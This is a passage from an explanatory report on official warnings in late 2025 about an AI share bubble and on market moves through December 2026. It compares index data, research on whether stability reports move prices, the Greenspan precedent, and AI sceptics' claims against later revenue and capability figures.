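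In November 2026, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Gourinchas's claim that debt was not paying for the boom was no longer true. The evidence so far is more consistent with his conclusion that a bust was unlikely to be systemic, as the Bank found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. But the autumn's share-price swings did not involve large defaults by AI borrowers, so they were only a mild test of that conclusion.

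### Room for a response

The IMF said in January 2026 that central banks would need to cut interest rates quickly to support spending if AI shares crashed. By November, doing so looked harder because conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices, which added to inflation, and investors expected higher interest rates. The Bank of England thought AI investment might also be helping to push up rates around the world by increasing demand for capital.

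A crash would ease some of this pressure, because AI companies would borrow less and weaker spending would reduce inflation. Governments would find it harder to help. Their debts were still growing, and bond yields in several advanced economies were near their highest in almost two decades, so any rescue or stimulus would be expensive to finance.

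## How markets and AI sceptics responded

US share prices barely reacted to the warnings of October 2025. The S&P 500 set new records within three weeks and went much higher in 2026, before AI shares fell steeply that November. On 4 December 2026 the index was still 8% above its level on the day the Bank of England published its warning. The best-known AI sceptics, unlike the officials, argued that the technology or the business built on it would fail. The technology has since done better than they expected, but it is not yet clear whether the business will succeed.

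### The week of the warnings

On 8 October 2025, the day of Georgieva's first speech and the publication of the FPC's record, the S&P 500 rose 0.6% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose 1.1%, both to record highs. AI shares led the gains, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 10/8/2025* (2025). The S&P 500 fell 0.3% the next day.

| Close | S&P 500 | Compared with 8 October 2025 | Nasdaq Composite | Compared with 8 October 2025 |
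|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | 6,714.59 | −0.6% | 22,788.36 | −1.1% |
| 8 October 2025 | 6,753.72 | | 23,043.38 | |
| 10 October 2025 | 6,552.51 | −3.0% | 22,204.43 | −3.6% |
| 13 October 2025 | 6,654.72 | −1.5% | 22,694.61 | −1.5% |
| 14 October 2025 | 6,644.31 | −1.6% | 22,521.70 | −2.3% |
| 20 November 2025 | 6,538.76 | −3.2% | 22,078.05 | −4.2% |
| 20 November 2026 | 6,910.39 | +2.3% | 22,617.73 | −1.8% |
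| 4 December 2026 | 7,297.07 | +8.0% | 24,186.78 | +5.0% |

The big fall that week had another cause. On 10 October, President Trump threatened a large increase in tariffs on Chinese goods in response to China's limits on rare earth exports, and the S&P 500 had its worst day since April. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 10/10/2025* (2025) added that shares "may have been primed for a drop" after their long rally. That is close to the FPC's view that high valuations would make a fall worse, whatever caused it.

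Trump softened his tone over the weekend, and on 13 October the market recovered more than half of the loss, the Associated Press reported. The IMF published its two reports the next day. The S&P 500 fell 0.2% that day. Most shares rose, but Nvidia, the chip maker Broadcom and others pulled the index down. The Associated Press summary of the day mentioned the trade dispute with China but not the IMF.

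The warnings may have had a small effect. But the market often moves by a few tenths of a percent for no clear reason, and there was also a tariff scare that week, so nobody could detect an effect of that size.

### Prices from late 2025 to December 2026

By 28 October 2025 the S&P 500 had reached 6,890.89, its third record in three days, according to WTOP. Doubts about AI spending then helped push it down about 5% by the close on 20 November. It recovered before the end of the year, and WTOP reported on 30 December that it was on track for an annual gain of more than 17%.

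The Nasdaq set its last record before the sell-off on 6 October 2026. The S&P 500 closed at 6,910.39 on 20 November and was by then in a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its peak. That peak must have been at least 7,678, so the market rose by at least 14% after the FPC's warning before falling.

The first steep fall came on 5 November 2026, just after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq lost 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its record, and the 100 large companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that investors feared newly elected Democratic governors would pause data centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put at risk about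 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record.

Stocks fell again two weeks later. On 20 November the S&P 500 dropped 3.7% and the Nasdaq 5.3%, completing their worst week since April 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the US securities regulator was examining its accounts. It had lost more than 40% since 6 October. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell 8.5% on its second day as a listed company.

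The market soon recovered part of the loss, with its best week in more than a year at the end of November, but it still finished the month lower, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). On 4 December the S&P 500 dropped 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2.4% after reports that OpenAI's revenue was well below its target. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also attributed the fall to troubles at Nvidia, including an expected delay to its quarterly report and a Senate hearing over chips that may have been diverted.

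An hour before the close that day, more shares in the S&P 500 were up than down, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A few very large companies dragged down the index while the typical company was doing fine, which is the danger of concentration that the IMF had described.

A correction came 13 months after the warning, from a much higher starting point. An investor who sold the S&P 500 on 8 October 2025 could have bought it back slightly cheaper in November 2025, but not at the close on 20 November 2026. Selling the Nasdaq would have made less difference, because its 5% gain in almost 14 months, before dividends, was about what a savings account paying 4% a year would have earned.

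### Whether official warnings move prices

Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher made the most thorough attempt to find out in *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* (2010). They collected 357 financial stability reports and 720 speeches and interviews by central bank governors, covering 36 countries from 1996 to September 2009. They used software to score the wording of each text for optimism, then divided the texts into pessimistic, neutral and optimistic thirds.

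To isolate the effect of a publication, the researchers estimated how shares would have moved without it. For each country, they modelled the daily return on financial companies' shares, using only days at least 60 days away from any report or speech. The model accounted for the previous day's return, world financial shares, the day of the week, recent trends and volatility, and how far prices were from their long-run average. The excess return is the actual return minus the model's prediction. If the model predicts a rise of 0.5% and shares fall by 0.2%, the excess return is −0.7%.

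Shares moved in the direction of the report's tone about 60% of the time. The average effect was 0.32% on the day of publication and grew to about 2% over the next five to ten weeks. Most of the effect came from optimistic reports, which raised share prices by 2.9% over 45 trading days, while pessimistic reports lowered them only slightly. The journal version, *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014), found no significant lasting effect for pessimistic reports.

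In one study of central bank speeches, the speeches had little effect on returns in calm times and made markets more volatile. They had more effect in the 2007–2010 financial crisis, and a single speech moved prices more than one in a series. Georgieva's two speeches nine days apart would count as a series, although she does not run a central bank and the study did not cover the IMF.

A later study by Bank of England staff and academics, *Have FSRs got news for you?* (Sowerbutts, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019), found even less. It compared the shares of British financial companies with the wider market in the days after 16 of the Bank's stability reports, published between December 2010 and June 2018, and then did the same for randomly chosen days. After 15 of the reports, the excess return was within the range that covered 90% of the random days. The exception came in July 2016, just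 after the Brexit referendum, when bank shares were moving for other reasons, and one result in 16 outside that range is also about what chance would produce.

They suggested that investors could largely predict what the Bank would say. Another possible explanation is that the reports are too complex for prices to react within days.

Both studies looked at how financial companies' shares responded to statements from their own central bank. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee and the IMF warned about the shares of American technology companies, which neither regulates. Investors had less reason to expect these warnings to lead to action that would affect the companies' profits, so an even weaker response is unsurprising.

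### The Greenspan precedent

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gave the most famous warning of this kind on 5 December 1996. In a speech in Washington, he asked how policymakers could know when "irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". The Tokyo market fell about 3% the next day, but the S&P 500 lost only 0.6%.

| Close | S&P 500 | Compared with the speech | Nasdaq Composite | Compared with the speech |
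|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 5 December 1996 | 744.38 | | 1,300.12 | |
| Peak, March 2000 | 1,527.46 | +105% | 5,048.62 | +288% |
| Low, 9 October 2002 | 776.76 | +4% | 1,114.11 | −14% |

Prices more than doubled in the 39 months after Greenspan's speech. At the bottom of the crash that followed, the S&P 500 was still slightly higher than when he spoke, and only the Nasdaq was lower. Investors who sold technology shares after the speech could briefly buy them back for less in the spring of 1997, but those who missed that chance had to wait until 2002.

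Greenspan was right that investors could get carried away, but his speech was useless for deciding when to sell. The same may prove true of the 2025 warnings, although they came when shares were much more expensive. According to the economist Robert Shiller's data, the CAPE of US shares was about 28 in December 1996, 44 around the 2000 peak and 40 in October 2025. The S&P 500 rose by about a third in the 14 months after Greenspan's speech, compared with 8% this time.

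### What investors already believed

Many professional investors already shared the officials' concerns before reading their warnings. In Bank of America's fund manager survey of October 2025, 54% of respondents said AI shares were in a bubble, and a record 60% said shares worldwide were overvalued. This fits Sowerbutts and colleagues' explanation that prices did not react because the warnings were not news to most investors.

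The same fund managers held only 3.8% of their portfolios in cash, which is low for the survey. This makes sense if they expected prices to rise further before falling. A manager who sells too early can lose clients long before a crash, as happened after 1996.

### The sceptics' claims

The officials said prices left little room for disappointment, which could be true even if AI was an excellent technology. The sceptics claimed the disappointment was already visible, either in the companies' finances or in the technology itself.

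In *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (July 2025), Ed Zitron, a technology writer and public relations executive, estimated that five large technology companies would spend about $560 billion on AI infrastructure over two years and get about $35 billion in revenue from it. He argued that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would never earn a proper return because it cost too much to run and did too little for customers.

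Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, imitate patterns in their training data without reliably understanding the world, and that making them bigger will not fix this. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2025, he cited OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 model as evidence that this approach would not produce general intelligence.

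Both essays predate the October warnings, so neither is a reply to them. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote after the warnings, but about company accounts rather than the officials. In November 2025 he argued on X that the hyperscalers were overestimating how long their chips would last. He estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

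Burry's claim is the closest to the officials' concerns, because he disputes the profits that made AI shares look reasonably priced. Zitron makes a much stronger claim, that the business can never be profitable. If he is right, prices have to fall a long way, but the officials could be right about prices even if he is wrong. Marcus could be right about general intelligence without much effect on shareholders, because a flawed system can still sell well.

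### The sceptics and the evidence of 2026

Marcus's prediction has fared worst, since recent progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that the approach had reached its limits. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 the group reported a new record of 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of that trend. In October OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science, as *The New York Times* reported.

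Marcus had already made a good reply in July 2025. He argued that the best new models were no longer pure language models, because they also ran code and used other conventional tools, a hybrid approach he had long recommended. He may deserve some credit for that, but it does not help the case against AI shares. Investors were betting that AI would become more capable, and it did, whichever design was responsible.

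Zitron's case is harder to judge because the figures partly support it and partly contradict it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a *Fortune* report on its securities filing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Together, the two companies had annualised revenue of almost $120 billion, more than three times Zitron's estimate for five much larger companies. The comparison is rough, since some of that money goes to the larger companies to pay for computing, but it rules out the idea that few customers would pay.

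It is less clear whether they will pay enough. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after a profit in the previous one. The operating loss was only about 3% of revenue, and most of the much larger net loss of $23.3 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic's $895 billion of future spending commitments are more worrying, as they equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless the bills come due over a very long period, Anthropic can pay them only if its sales keep growing fast or investors keep supplying money. Its quarterly sales growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%.

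The best evidence for Zitron's view is that OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, which works out to about $62 billion. His strongest reply to the growth figures is that AI companies have shown they can sell computing power for roughly what it costs them, which is much easier than earning a return on the trillions of dollars the industry plans to spend.

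Customers' results also give him some support. According to Census Bureau figures, about a quarter of American businesses were using AI by late 2026, and the share was rising only gradually. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no higher than a year earlier. These figures could mean that AI is useful but businesses are slow to absorb it, though AI companies with large bills may not be able to wait for them to do so.

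### Which of the FPC's triggers appeared

The FPC had listed several ways AI could disappoint investors, and some fit the falls of late 2026 better than others. Disappointing capability was not a main cause. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, got a muted response, but Epoch AI found that it roughly tied with the best model available. The falls also did not follow a breakthrough that made data centres less necessary, unlike the fall in January 2025 after DeepSeek's model.

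Investors' concerns in November matched the FPC's warning about supply more closely. The FPC had worried about shortages, and investors worried that state governments would stop companies from building data centres. The committee had not mentioned local politics, but the effect is much the same for a company that has ordered chips and has nowhere to install them.

OpenAI seems to have missed its target because of slow adoption, competition or both. Its revenue stalled soon after a quarter in which Anthropic's grew by almost half, so it may have been losing customers to Anthropic while the overall market kept growing. That would hurt OpenAI's investors and companies that depend on its orders, but it would not mean that demand for AI was falling.

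Some of the pressure had little to do with AI's prospects. By early December the ten-year US government bond yield was about 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again within days. Nvidia also had problems with regulators and the Senate.
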